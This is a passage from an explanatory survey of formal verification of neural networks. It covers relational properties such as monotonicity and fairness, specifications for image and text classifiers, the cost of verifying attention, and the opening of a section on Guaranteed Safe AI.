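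A learned database index uses a network to predict a record's storage position from its key. The specification divides the keys into intervals and gives the range of positions that the network may predict for each interval. This limits the prediction error for every key, including untested ones. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in this group, which also covers networks that estimate the size of query results and choose the quality of streamed video. But a real learned index is a tree of small networks, in which the first chooses the next. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the researchers trained one larger network to stand in for the tree, and the proofs apply to that network rather than to the tree itself.

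On a power grid, a network can predict how much each generator should produce to meet demand, which is normally the result of a slow optimisation. The specification consists of constraints on the grid itself:

- The power entering and leaving each junction must balance.
- No transmission line may carry more than its limit.
- Each generator must stay within its range.
- Each voltage must stay within its range.

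The verifier checks that no violation exceeds a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved this for 62 of the 69 instances, found counterexamples for six, and left one unresolved. The output condition is a real engineering requirement, but each input region is a neighbourhood of one demand pattern that is known to have a valid solution. Like proofs of pointwise robustness, these proofs therefore do not cover the inputs between neighbourhoods.

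Collins Aerospace contributed networks that use in-flight sensor readings to predict how long a component will last. Some specifications require the predicted life to fall in an expected range whenever the readings fall in given ranges. For example, one might require a short predicted life whenever vibration is high. Others require robustness or monotonicity around individual readings. Seven verifiers settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17.

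### Does the method need an existing system?

ACAS Xu had a lookup table before it had networks, so engineers already knew what advice to expect. One objection is that functional verification may work only for networks that imitate a conventional system. If so, it would not help the many people who use machine learning because no conventional system can do the task.

The objection is partly right about ACAS Xu, since the table showed that the counterexample to property 8 was an error. But a proof is still useful when a table exists. The networks that replace the table are several hundred times smaller and also give advice for inputs between its entries, so someone has to check that they are safe.

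Most of the ten properties do not depend on the table. A pilot who had never seen it could write property 3, given inputs with a physical meaning, such as distance and speed, and a clear idea of the right response. Even then, experts can write a requirement and change their minds when they see what breaks it, as happened with property 2.

The objection applies to some of the later examples more than others. It applies to a learned index, because the database already contains the correct position of every record. It does not apply to the power-grid networks, because their constraints come from physics and equipment limits and would be the same without the existing conventional optimiser. Nor does it apply to the if-then rules for component life, which rest on engineers' expectations of how parts wear out, though such rules can specify only roughly what the answer should be.

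Safety certificates for controllers are the clearest exception. A certificate is a function, here a network, that marks out a set of safe states for a machine. Every state in the set must obey the safety limits, and the controller must never take the machine out of the set. Both conditions follow from the meaning of safety, so engineers can specify them without copying an earlier controller. Three verifiers settled all 12 instances in the 2026 competition, proving six and finding counterexamples for six. The engineers still need a mathematical model of how the machine moves, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

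All these networks take measurements or other meaningful quantities as inputs. Networks that interpret camera images are harder to verify. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in their recommendations that it may be impossible to verify some vision algorithms against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, but that researchers could in principle write such properties for other parts of the vehicle, such as planning. Later examples are consistent with this distinction.

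Some requirements can be stated without knowing the correct answer. For example, if one database query covers everything that another does and more, a network that estimates the size of query results should not give the broader query a smaller estimate.

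## Properties that compare runs: monotonicity, fairness and global robustness

A relational property, a kind of hyperproperty, compares two or more runs of a system. For example, a network that estimates how many results a database query will return should never give a broader query a smaller estimate. If it predicts 600 results for a narrow query and 500 for a broader one, either estimate could be right, but both cannot be. A counterexample to a relational property is therefore a set of inputs, usually a pair.

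Checking pointwise robustness takes only one new run at a time because one of the two inputs is fixed. That input's label is already known, so a single nearby input with a different label is a counterexample. Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a global property has no fixed reference point. Both inputs can be anywhere in the permitted range, so the verifier has to search over pairs.

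### Five relational properties

Suppose a network f scores loan applications using income, debt, gender and a few other inputs, with every numerical input on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives a formula for each property and an example for this network.

| Property | Formula, for all permitted x and x′ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in input i | If x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) | A higher income never lowers the score |
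| Lipschitz continuity with constant K | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ K‖x − x′‖∞ | With K = 2, inputs within 0.01 of each other get scores within 0.02, inputs within 0.1 get scores within 0.2, and so on |
| Global robustness | If ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ | Any two applications within 0.01 of each other get scores within 0.05 |
| Dependency fairness | If x and x′ differ only in a sensitive input, they get the same decision | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the decision |
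| Equivalence of f and g | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖∞ ≤ τ | A smaller network that replaces f gives every applicant nearly the same score |

A score that rises very steeply with income is monotonic but may not be globally robust. Lipschitz continuity is stronger than global robustness because it limits the change in score in proportion to the distance between inputs, while global robustness sets one limit for all distances up to ε. Dependency fairness is a version of individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. Equivalence compares two networks on the same input, whereas the other properties compare runs of one network on different inputs.

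These formulas are easy to get wrong. Boetius and Leue's printed formula for monotonicity constrains only the input that rises and does not hold the others fixed. If that input is income, any two applicants with the same income would have to get the same score whatever their debts, because the formula would apply to them in both directions, and a network could satisfy it only by ignoring every input except income.

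### Verifying two copies at once

An ordinary verifier handles one network with one list of inputs. To use it on a relational property, researchers build a product network:

1. Make two copies of the network, with the same weights.
2. Link their inputs through the precondition, such as x ≤ x′.
3. Combine the two outputs into one number, such as f(x′) − f(x).
4. Ask the verifier to prove that this number meets the postcondition, such as never being negative.

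Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, write each layer of the product network as a larger matrix, with the original weights W repeated on the diagonal:

[ W 0 ]
[ 0 W ]

The zeros keep the copies from affecting each other. Boetius and Leue also put a small network in front to generate the permitted pairs. For monotonicity, this network takes any two incomes and sends the smaller to the first copy and the larger to the second. ReLUs can do this exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Another small network at the end outputs a non-negative number exactly when the pair satisfies the property. They prove that the combined network never outputs a negative number if and only if the original network has the relational property. They ran no experiments, but existing tools such as α,β-CROWN accept networks of this shape.

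The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with inputs from 0 to 2, is small enough to analyse by hand. Monotonicity requires that f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. The first ReLU outputs x throughout this range, so only the second switches between inactive and active, at x = 1.

| Second ReLU at x | Second ReLU at x′ | f(x′) − f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x′ − x, which is not negative because x ≤ x′ |
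| Off | On | 1 − x, which is not negative because x ≤ 1 |
| On | On | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| On | Off | Impossible, because x would be greater than x′ |

The difference is never negative in the three consistent cases, which proves that f is monotonic.

The proof must use the condition x ≤ x′, which links the two inputs. If a verifier bounds each copy separately, even perfect bounds show only that each output lies between 0 and 1, so the difference f(x′) − f(x) could be anything from −1 to 1. A difference of −1 would require f(x) = 1 and f(x′) = 0, so x would be at least 1 and x′ would be 0. This contradicts x ≤ x′, but the separate bounds don't take that condition into account.

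The product network also has twice as many inputs and ReLUs as the original. If the original has 2^n combinations of "on" and "off" ReLUs, the product network has 2^(2n), so a verifier has many more combinations to check in the worst case.

### Bounding the difference

A verifier can keep the link by tracking how much each unit changes from one run to the other. If the input to a ReLU rises by d, its output rises by at least 0 and at most d. In the example, moving from x to x′ raises the input of both ReLUs by d = x′ − x. The first ReLU never cuts anything off, so its output rises by exactly d, while the output of the second rises by between 0 and d. Subtracting the second from the first gives

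0 ≤ f(x′) − f(x) ≤ d

The lower bound proves monotonicity without splitting into cases. Together, the two bounds also prove that f is Lipschitz continuous with K = 1, so inputs within 0.1 of each other have outputs within 0.1. Separate bounds on the copies would allow the outputs to differ by 1, however close the inputs were.

In deeper networks, positive and negative weights mix, and the verifier often cannot determine whether the input to a hidden unit rises or falls between the two runs. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SABRE, which branches by splitting the problem into a case where the unit's input rises and a case where it falls, instead of splitting the ReLU into "on" and "off". The tighter bounds apply in each case. SABRE chooses the next unit by estimating how much each possible split would tighten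 the bounds on the final output.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems, using networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons and time limits from seven minutes to two hours. SABRE first runs RaVeN, an earlier tool that bounds the differences without splitting, and then works on the problems RaVeN does not resolve. The last column gives the better result from two methods that split individual ReLUs instead.

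| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Further problems solved by splitting differences | Further problems solved by splitting ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

Splitting on differences did better everywhere except on CIFAR-10. Even so, RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. The method is also incomplete, because splitting a difference narrows the range of possible changes in a ReLU's output but does not always fix the change exactly. Some true properties therefore remain unproved.

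The word "global" also describes the image problems less accurately than the ACAS Xu problems, which use the networks' operating ranges. In the image problems, no pixel in either image may differ from one known image by more than 12/256. The proofs compare all close pairs within that limit, but like pointwise proofs, they do not cover most possible images.

### A common format for relational problems

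The original VNN-LIB format described one network per problem, so anyone who wanted to compare runs first had to combine them into a single product network. A VNN-LIB 2.0 specification can refer to several networks and link their inputs and outputs directly. Benchmarks can therefore include monotonicity and equivalence properties without this step, and the 2026 competition included monotonic and isomorphic versions of the ACAS Xu problems. Isomorphic networks have the same layout but may have different weights.

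A verifier can compare two networks more easily if they are identical. If both have weights W at a layer and their inputs to it differ by Δ, their weighted sums differ by exactly WΔ. If the second network has different weights W′, the difference also includes (W′ − W) times the second network's inputs to that layer. This extra term remains even when the two networks' inputs are equal, and it can grow from layer to layer.

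### The problem with decision boundaries

For a classifier, the most obvious form of global robustness is that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label. No useful classifier with continuous inputs has this property, because a series of steps no longer than ε can connect any two inputs. If no step may change the label, all inputs must have the same label.

Researchers have therefore weakened the property near decision boundaries. The formula for global robustness in the table above limits the change in score, but a small change in score can still change a label. Boetius and Leue also formalise a version that exempts inputs to which the classifier gives an extra label meaning "not robust here". Two papers from 2024 instead exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence.

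Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure confidence as a probability. A function called softmax converts a classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest probability is the network's confidence. For a chosen threshold κ, the property is:

if x and x′ are close and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same label

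Athavale and colleagues built this into Marabou with a product network. Marabou handles only piecewise linear functions, so they replaced softmax with a piecewise linear approximation. With two classes, the approximation error is very small. With three, it can reach about 0.17, so a proof at a threshold of 0.9 requires checking the approximate network at about 0.73. With ten classes, as in digit recognition, the error can reach 0.5. They limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

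They tested networks with up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people. On German Credit, which classifies 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. The networks for the other three datasets were robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

That result is less impressive than it sounds for the two of those networks with only two classes. Their confidence is above 0.5 everywhere except exactly on the decision boundary, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts almost no inputs. The proofs suggest, by the stepping argument, that numerical inputs hardly affect these networks' labels. One of the two, trained on a census dataset called Adult, predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 and is 77% accurate. A network that Khedr and Shoukry trained on the same dataset reached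 84.55%.

### Finding the lowest safe confidence

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, look for the lowest confidence at which a network is robust, instead of choosing a threshold in advance. They define confidence as the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class. This measure avoids softmax, but its scale differs between networks.

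The classifier that labels x "high" when f(x) ≥ 0.5 shows how the bound works. If the score for "high" is f(x) and the score for "low" is 1 − f(x), the confidence in "high" is 2f(x) − 1. When x can change by up to 0.1, every input from 0.6 upwards keeps the label "high", but inputs just below 0.6 can change label. The confidence at 0.6 is 0.2, so the minimal robust bound is 0.2. When x can change by up to 0.6, no confidence is high enough to guarantee that the label stays the same, because even the input 1, which has the maximum confidence of 1, can move to 0.4, where the label is "low".

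Their tool, VHAGaR, encodes the two copies of the network as one optimisation problem and searches for the input classified with the highest confidence whose label can still change. An attack first finds some inputs whose labels change, which gives a lower bound on that confidence. The solver then tightens the lower and upper bounds, so it can return a valid range even if it runs out of time. VHAGaR also shortens the search by computing how units in the two copies depend on each other. For example, if a change only darkens an image, no pixel in the second copy's input can be brighter than the same pixel in the first's.

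Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons and expressed each bound as a percentage of the highest confidence the network can reach. After at most three hours, the average gap between VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 154.7 for a search using Marabou. Marabou's upper bounds on the MNIST networks were uninformative because they were all above 100%.

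The table gives results for the largest MNIST network, averaged over classes. The last column shows the highest confidence at which the researchers found a label change, starting from 70,000 images in the dataset.

| Change to the image | Minimal robust bound | Highest failure found from dataset images |
|---|---|---|
| Black 5 × 5 square in the corner | 2% | 0% |
| Black 5 × 5 square near the centre | 18–19% | 5% |
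| Up to 0.05 in every pixel | 25% | 12% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 79% | 15% |
| Shift of 1 to 3 pixels in each direction | 99% | 25% |

The guarantee for rotations starts at a confidence of 79%, but the network's highest confidence on any image in the dataset was 42% on the same scale, so the guarantee covers none of them. The network may still classify most rotated digits correctly. VHAGaR's guarantee must hold for every possible arrangement of pixels, including noise, because nobody has a formal description of which images count as digits. The last column suggests that the most confident failures come from inputs that look unlike the dataset, though sampling could also have missed some digits.

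Both repairs also make the property easier to satisfy for a network with low confidence. A network whose confidence never reaches the threshold satisfies the property even if it isn't robust anywhere, as Athavale and colleagues acknowledge. A proof therefore needs to be reported with the share of real inputs on which the network's confidence is above the threshold.

### Training networks to have the property

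Most networks trained only for accuracy do not satisfy strict relational properties. Khedr and Shoukry built CertiFair to train fairer ones. During training, it uses the product network to bound how much the outputs for similar people can differ, and adds this bound to the training loss. After training, a complete verifier divides the input space into one group for each combination of categories and checks each group for counterexamples.

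The networks had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons each. In the table, two people count as similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CertiFair | Groups proved fair, ordinary training | Groups proved fair, CertiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German Credit | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
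| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

Each network lost two or three percentage points of accuracy. The fairness figures are percentages of groups, not people, and a group fails if it has even one counterexample. They therefore do not measure how many real applicants the network treats differently.

Khedr and Shoukry also compared global checks with checks around the people in the data. For one definition of similarity on the Adult dataset, the verifier found no unfair treatment near any of these people, but it could prove only 66% of the groups fair. As with pointwise robustness, checks around known examples may not cover new ones.

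Under a looser test, people counted as similar even if their numerical inputs differed slightly. On Adult, CertiFair produced a network that passed this test for every group and was still 82.34% accurate. By the stepping argument, that network cannot use age or weekly working hours to classify people within a group differently. The formula required more than equal treatment of people who differ only in race, and the network satisfied it by not using information that may have been relevant.

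*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) builds the property into the network's structure. A large network computes intermediate values, and two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each value. The network clips every value to these limits before a final linear layer produces the output. A solver can then check whether any values within the limits could violate the property, without analysing the large network. If none can, the property holds whatever the large network computes.

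Francobaldi and colleagues alternate between training the network for accuracy and removing violations that the solver finds. For every network they report, training ended with a proof that no violation remained. They used the same method for monotonicity, global robustness and fairness.

The guarantee restricts the large network more than the property requires, because the solver treats the intermediate values of the two runs as independent even when both runs have the same input. If the property allows scores to differ by 0.2, the large network can therefore move the score for any one input by at most 0.2. Monotonicity allows no decrease at all, so the upper and lower limits must produce the same output, and the large network cannot change that output.

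The robustness experiment shows a similar trade-off. The task was to recognise the digit zero among 1,000 MNIST images, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. SMiLE gave a correct and provably robust answer on 90.57% of images, compared with 99.00% for CROWN-IBP, which trains for robustness around known examples. But CROWN-IBP took 11.20 seconds to classify the images and check its answers, while SMiLE took 0.03 seconds. SMiLE's global proof already limits how far any score can move, so it only has to check whether each score is far enough from the boundary. On fairness, SMiLE was more accurate than CertiFair on all three datasets tested, with similar or better measured fairness.

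### Does a proof of fairness show fair treatment?

A proof of dependency fairness shows only that changing the sensitive input alone never changes the decision. A counterexample can be strong evidence against a network. Athavale and colleagues found two inputs to their COMPAS network that differed in ethnicity and received different predictions about reoffending, one of them with a confidence of 0.969. They could prove fairness only above a confidence of 0.999, and the proof took almost three hours.

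A proof is much weaker evidence of fair treatment, because a developer can satisfy the formula by deleting the sensitive input. Boetius and Leue call the criterion overly simplistic for this reason, and Khedr and Shoukry warn that other inputs often reveal the missing attribute. Suppose a bank's network rejects everyone who works part-time, and most part-time applicants are women. Changing only the gender on an application never changes the decision, so the formula holds, even though the network rejects far more women than men. Whether that is fair depends on whether part-time work is a good reason to refuse a loan, which the formula does not address.

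A network that rejects everyone also satisfies the formula, so Khedr and Shoukry report how often each network gives a positive answer. On the Law School dataset, under the looser definition of similarity, the network was more consistent after fairness training, but its share of positive answers fell from 21.51% to 9.10%.

The adjustments that make these properties provable can weaken them further. Francobaldi and colleagues limit how much a change of race can alter the score that a network converts to a probability. Their loosest limit on the Law School dataset is 5, which would still allow a change of race to move the predicted chance of admission from 8% to 92%. Confidence thresholds exempt the applicants closest to the decision boundary, whose outcomes even a slight bias can decide.

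## Images and language: behaviour without a mathematical specification

Income, distance and speed have meanings that an engineer can use in a formula, but the brightness of a single pixel does not. For example, a self-driving car should brake for a pedestrian, but writing this as a condition on camera images would require a description that nobody has, covering every pattern of pixels that shows a pedestrian, at any distance, in any clothes and in any weather.

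In notes collected by Bloomfield and colleagues, Khlaaf and Ryan argued that the promise of Reluplex was limited because the specifications of perception systems such as cameras and lidar are unbounded and do not reduce to constraints that a tool could prove. The project went further, warning that some vision algorithms "may be intrinsically unverifiable".

Without a mathematical definition of which images show a pedestrian, researchers have two options. They can prove the requirement for a set of images they can define, and argue that this set is close enough to what the camera will see. Or they can let another network decide which images show a pedestrian. Either way, the proof rests on an unproved assumption, so its value depends on how good the evidence for that assumption is.

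### Describing images by how the camera moves

MetaRoom, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues used in VNN-COMP 2026, describes changes to an image as camera movements. The network assigns one of 20 labels to each image. Given a three-dimensional model of the scene, ordinary geometry determines what the camera would see from each position, so the precondition can be a range of movement in metres. An engineer can compare that range with the vibration of a real camera mount.

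A proof shows that the label stays the same for every camera position in that range, assuming that the model of the scene is accurate, nothing in the scene moves and the light does not change. The ranges are tiny, with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre. If each proof covers a shift of that size in either direction, one metre of movement along a single line in one scene would take 50,000 proofs.

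Researchers can cover larger changes with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Because the method relies on sampling, its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) applies it to portraits, where a network labels each pixel as eyes, lips, brows and so on. It varies each portrait in ways that realistic faces differ, whereas ordinary smoothing adds equal noise in every direction.

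At a noise level of 0.5, the new method guaranteed a correct label for 84.27% of pixels, compared with 26.87% for ordinary smoothing. On a stricter score, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the parts of the face, the results were 57.44% and 5.39%. The two guarantees cover different sets of images, so the higher score does not mean that the same claim became easier to prove. At a noise level of 1.0, the network with ordinary smoothing left fewer pixels unlabelled than at 0.5, but its predictions had become stable and wrong, with almost no overlap with the true regions.

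### Generated images as the precondition

A generative model is a network that produces images, and researchers can use the set of images it produces as a precondition. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its wing. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led Reluplex.) The controller receives images of 8 × 16 grey pixels, estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

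The proof has four steps:

1. Train a generator on 10,000 simulated runway images. Its inputs are p, θ and two extra numbers for variation that p and θ do not capture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
2. Feed the generator's output into the controller. The combined network has 4 inputs, whereas the controller alone has 128.
3. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and use a verifier to bound the steering angle in each cell.
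4. From those bounds, work out which cells the aircraft could enter next, and repeat.

The result is that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position with a reasonably small heading error. If the heading error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof assumes that the controller receives only images that the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues checked this assumption by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest generated image. They did not expect exact matches, because four inputs can produce only a thin surface within the 128-dimensional space of possible images. The proof may therefore not strictly cover even the training images. For future work, they suggest adding small amounts of noise to the generator's output to include images near the surface.

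The precondition was also partly a matter of judgement, because they narrowed it after seeing the first results. Each extra number originally ranged from −1 to 1, but the generator often produced unrealistic images near the edges, so they cut the range to −0.8 to 0.8. This removed 36% of the combinations. According to the distance measure, the generator matched the training images almost as well as before.

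Other simplifications made the proof possible. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original camera images were in colour and measured 200 × 360 pixels, and that a smaller network imitated the first generator because verifiers could not easily handle the larger one. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. Katz, Corso and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work.

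### A car that brakes for an obstacle

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the same idea to a car that must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 camera image, and a second chooses how hard to brake, 20 times a second. The paper divides the range of starting distances (0 to 60 metres) and speeds (0 to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells.

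| Images | Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier generator | *Scalable Surrogate Verification* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, earlier generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because the car has too little distance to stop, not because of the camera. At full braking the simulated car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so from a speed of v m/s it needs about v²/15.86 metres to stop. Roughly 32% of the starting combinations provide less distance than that, so no controller could prevent a collision in those cases.

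The earlier generator takes random numbers with no physical meaning, so a range of those numbers doesn't correspond to a clear set of conditions. Akinwande and colleagues trained a generator that also takes physical quantities, such as lighting, as inputs, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The conditions may change independently at every step, which allows more variation than a real road would.

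Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images only with held-out images from a driving simulator, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The earlier grey generator scored 0.449 and the new colour generator 0.823. The verifier decided every cell with the earlier generator but not with the new one, so the most complete proof concerns the less realistic images. The researchers state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

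### Learned changes in weather and light

A generator can also learn how conditions change a given image. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, introduced this approach, and Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used it for verification. The set of altered versions of an image x is

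S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

G is the generator, and z is a short list of numbers that selects a change, such as more fog. The networks μ and σ set the centre and scale of the changes for each image, and δ limits their size. The specification requires the classifier to give every image in S(x) the correct label of x.

Generators often end with an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values within limits, but many verifiers were designed for ReLUs. Wu and colleagues enclose the S-shaped function between straight lines and look for a counterexample. If the counterexample is possible only because the lines are loose, they tighten the lines near that counterexample and search again.

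Wong and Kolter proved a result about a standard type of generator. As Wu and colleagues explain it, if training succeeds, a real altered image will, with high probability, lie within a small distance β of some image in S(x). A proof about S(x) therefore does not necessarily cover the real image. It would if the classifier were also robust within β of every generated image, which is a stronger property to prove.

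Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They point out that a person can inspect a counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. But if the generator never learned to produce heavy snow, a successful proof will not cover heavy snow, and no counterexample will reveal the omission. The specification also starts from one labelled image at a time, so it shares the limited coverage of pointwise robustness, although its neighbourhoods are more meaningful.

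### Using one network to specify another

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put a second network into the specification itself. Suppose f controls a car and g recognises stop signs. The requirement to slow down at stop signs becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

This is a relation between the outputs of two networks, which a verifier can check. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on Marabou and tested it on networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits. Their language allows several recognisers in one formula, so an engineer could also build a requirement from human concepts such as "red", "eight-sided" and "facing the car", using a separate network to recognise each.

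The proof shows that f slows the car whenever g detects a sign, and it assumes that g detects signs correctly. If g misses a sign, the formula does not constrain f. If g detects a sign in an advertisement, the formula requires the car to slow down.

Suppose tests show that g recognises 99% of the stop signs on real roads. Together with the proof, this means that f slows down for at least 99% of them. But the team could have measured how often f slows down on the same test images, without any proof. The method is more useful if g is easier to trust than f, or if many companies share g. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could publish reference networks. Each manufacturer would then prove that its own controller agrees with the reference.

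The two networks might also make the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data and preferably giving it a different design. TIGARS had warned engineers not to assume that diverse components fail independently, and had advised them to measure how often the components fail together where possible.

Two separately trained networks are also unlikely to agree on every possible pattern of pixels, including random noise. Xie and colleagues complain that counterexamples to global properties are often inputs that would never occur in practice. They add another network to recognise realistic inputs and apply the requirement only to those. This makes the specification more reasonable, but nobody has proved that the added network is accurate.

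### Better languages for writing requirements

Specifications can go wrong even when everyone agrees on what they should mean. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the embedding gap, which separates the quantities people reason about from the numbers a network receives. A program first converts its data into numbers with a function e. The network f processes them, and another function u converts the result back. A proof about the program needs three parts:

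1. The network f satisfies a property of its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with that property, combined with e and u, satisfies a requirement in real-world terms.
3. If that requirement holds, the whole program behaves correctly.

Ordinary network verifiers prove only the first part. Suppose a program divides distances in metres by 100 before passing them to a network, and a requirement applies to obstacles up to 50 metres away. The network's input should then range from 0 to 0.5. If someone enters 0.05 as the upper limit instead, the verifier may return a valid proof that covers only the first five metres.

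Categorical variables cause a different problem. A program may store "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Verifiers handle one continuous range much faster than many separate values, so people commonly write the condition as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at x = 0.97, which means neither "no" nor "yes".

Vehicle is a specification language in which users write e and u as part of the requirement. It generates queries for a network verifier and can export the result to Agda, a tool for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Engineers can then prove the remaining parts in Agda. Vehicle also checks that lists of numbers have the right length before verification begins.

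Alberti and colleagues report that CAISAR can translate one specification for nine verifiers. It can express requirements involving several networks at once, for example that the first outputs of two five-input networks never differ by more than 0.125. Where a verifier cannot handle part of a specification, CAISAR rewrites that part as extra network layers. Alberti and colleagues say companies have used CAISAR, though the cases are not public.

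Both languages make specification mistakes less likely. In the original VNN-LIB, specifying robustness for one small image took a couple of thousand lines, and few people would notice an error in them. But neither language provides a definition of a pedestrian, so neither answers the TIGARS objection to vision. Users must still supply the definition as a formula, a dataset or another network.

### Sentences as points in space

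Text has a similar problem, because no formula describes all the sentences that share a meaning. The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP uses small networks that classify sentences. A separate language model first converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for sentences with similar meanings. The small network then assigns a label to the embedding. A verifier can check whether the network assigns the same label to every point in a given region of the embedding space.

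Suppose a chatbot must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. With invented embeddings of only two numbers, some sentences might look like this:

| Sentence | Embedding | Asks whether the chatbot is human? |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | (0.80, 0.60) | Yes |
| Am I talking to a machine? | (0.60, 0.90) | Yes |
| Is there a real person here? | (0.70, 0.75) | Yes |
| Do you sell robots? | (0.75, 0.65) | No |
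| ur a bot arent u | (0.50, 0.80) | Yes |

The smallest box around the first three sentences runs from 0.60 to 0.80 in the first number and from 0.60 to 0.90 in the second. "Do you sell robots?" lies inside this box, so if a verifier proves that the whole box gets the label "yes", the network must answer that question wrongly. The last sentence lies outside the box, so the proof does not cover it. A smaller box would exclude the question about sales but also some of the genuine ones.

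Almost every point in the box also corresponds to no sentence, so a counterexample may not match any text a user could type. The proof covers only the small classifier and assumes that the much larger model that supplies its input places sentences with the same meaning inside the box.

Another approach replaces individual words. If a film review has 30 replaceable words and each has five acceptable options, there are 5^30, or nearly 10^21, versions of the review. Instead of checking each one, a verifier can put a box around the embeddings of the five options at each position and bound the network's output over all the boxes together. This covers the network from the word embeddings onwards, but somebody must still decide which words are interchangeable. "Inexpensive" can replace "cheap" in a review of a restaurant, but not in "a cheap joke".

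### Attention is expensive to verify

Large language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compute, for each word, a weighted average of information from other words. The weights come from multiplying quantities that all depend on the input, and a later step divides the weights by their sum. A verifier therefore has to bound products and quotients of uncertain numbers, so the dependency problem of interval arithmetic recurs in every layer. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, x × x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1.

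Some verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, support transformers, and VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of small transformers that classify images. The braking study directly measures the computation required. In it, Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks for estimating distance from a colour image and counted how many cells they could prove safe in about ten GPU-hours.

| Network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error in distance |
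|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

At a similar size and accuracy, attention more than halved the number of proofs. The original benchmark's network estimated distance more than twice as accurately as the others but was the hardest to verify, so the main colour results use the less accurate convolutional network.

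A language model with seven billion parameters is about 4,000 times larger than the biggest network in this comparison. It also generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the next input. Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would still need a formula that separates harmful answers from acceptable ones.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers argue that powerful AI systems should have such guarantees all the same. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk systems provide three things:

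- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable.
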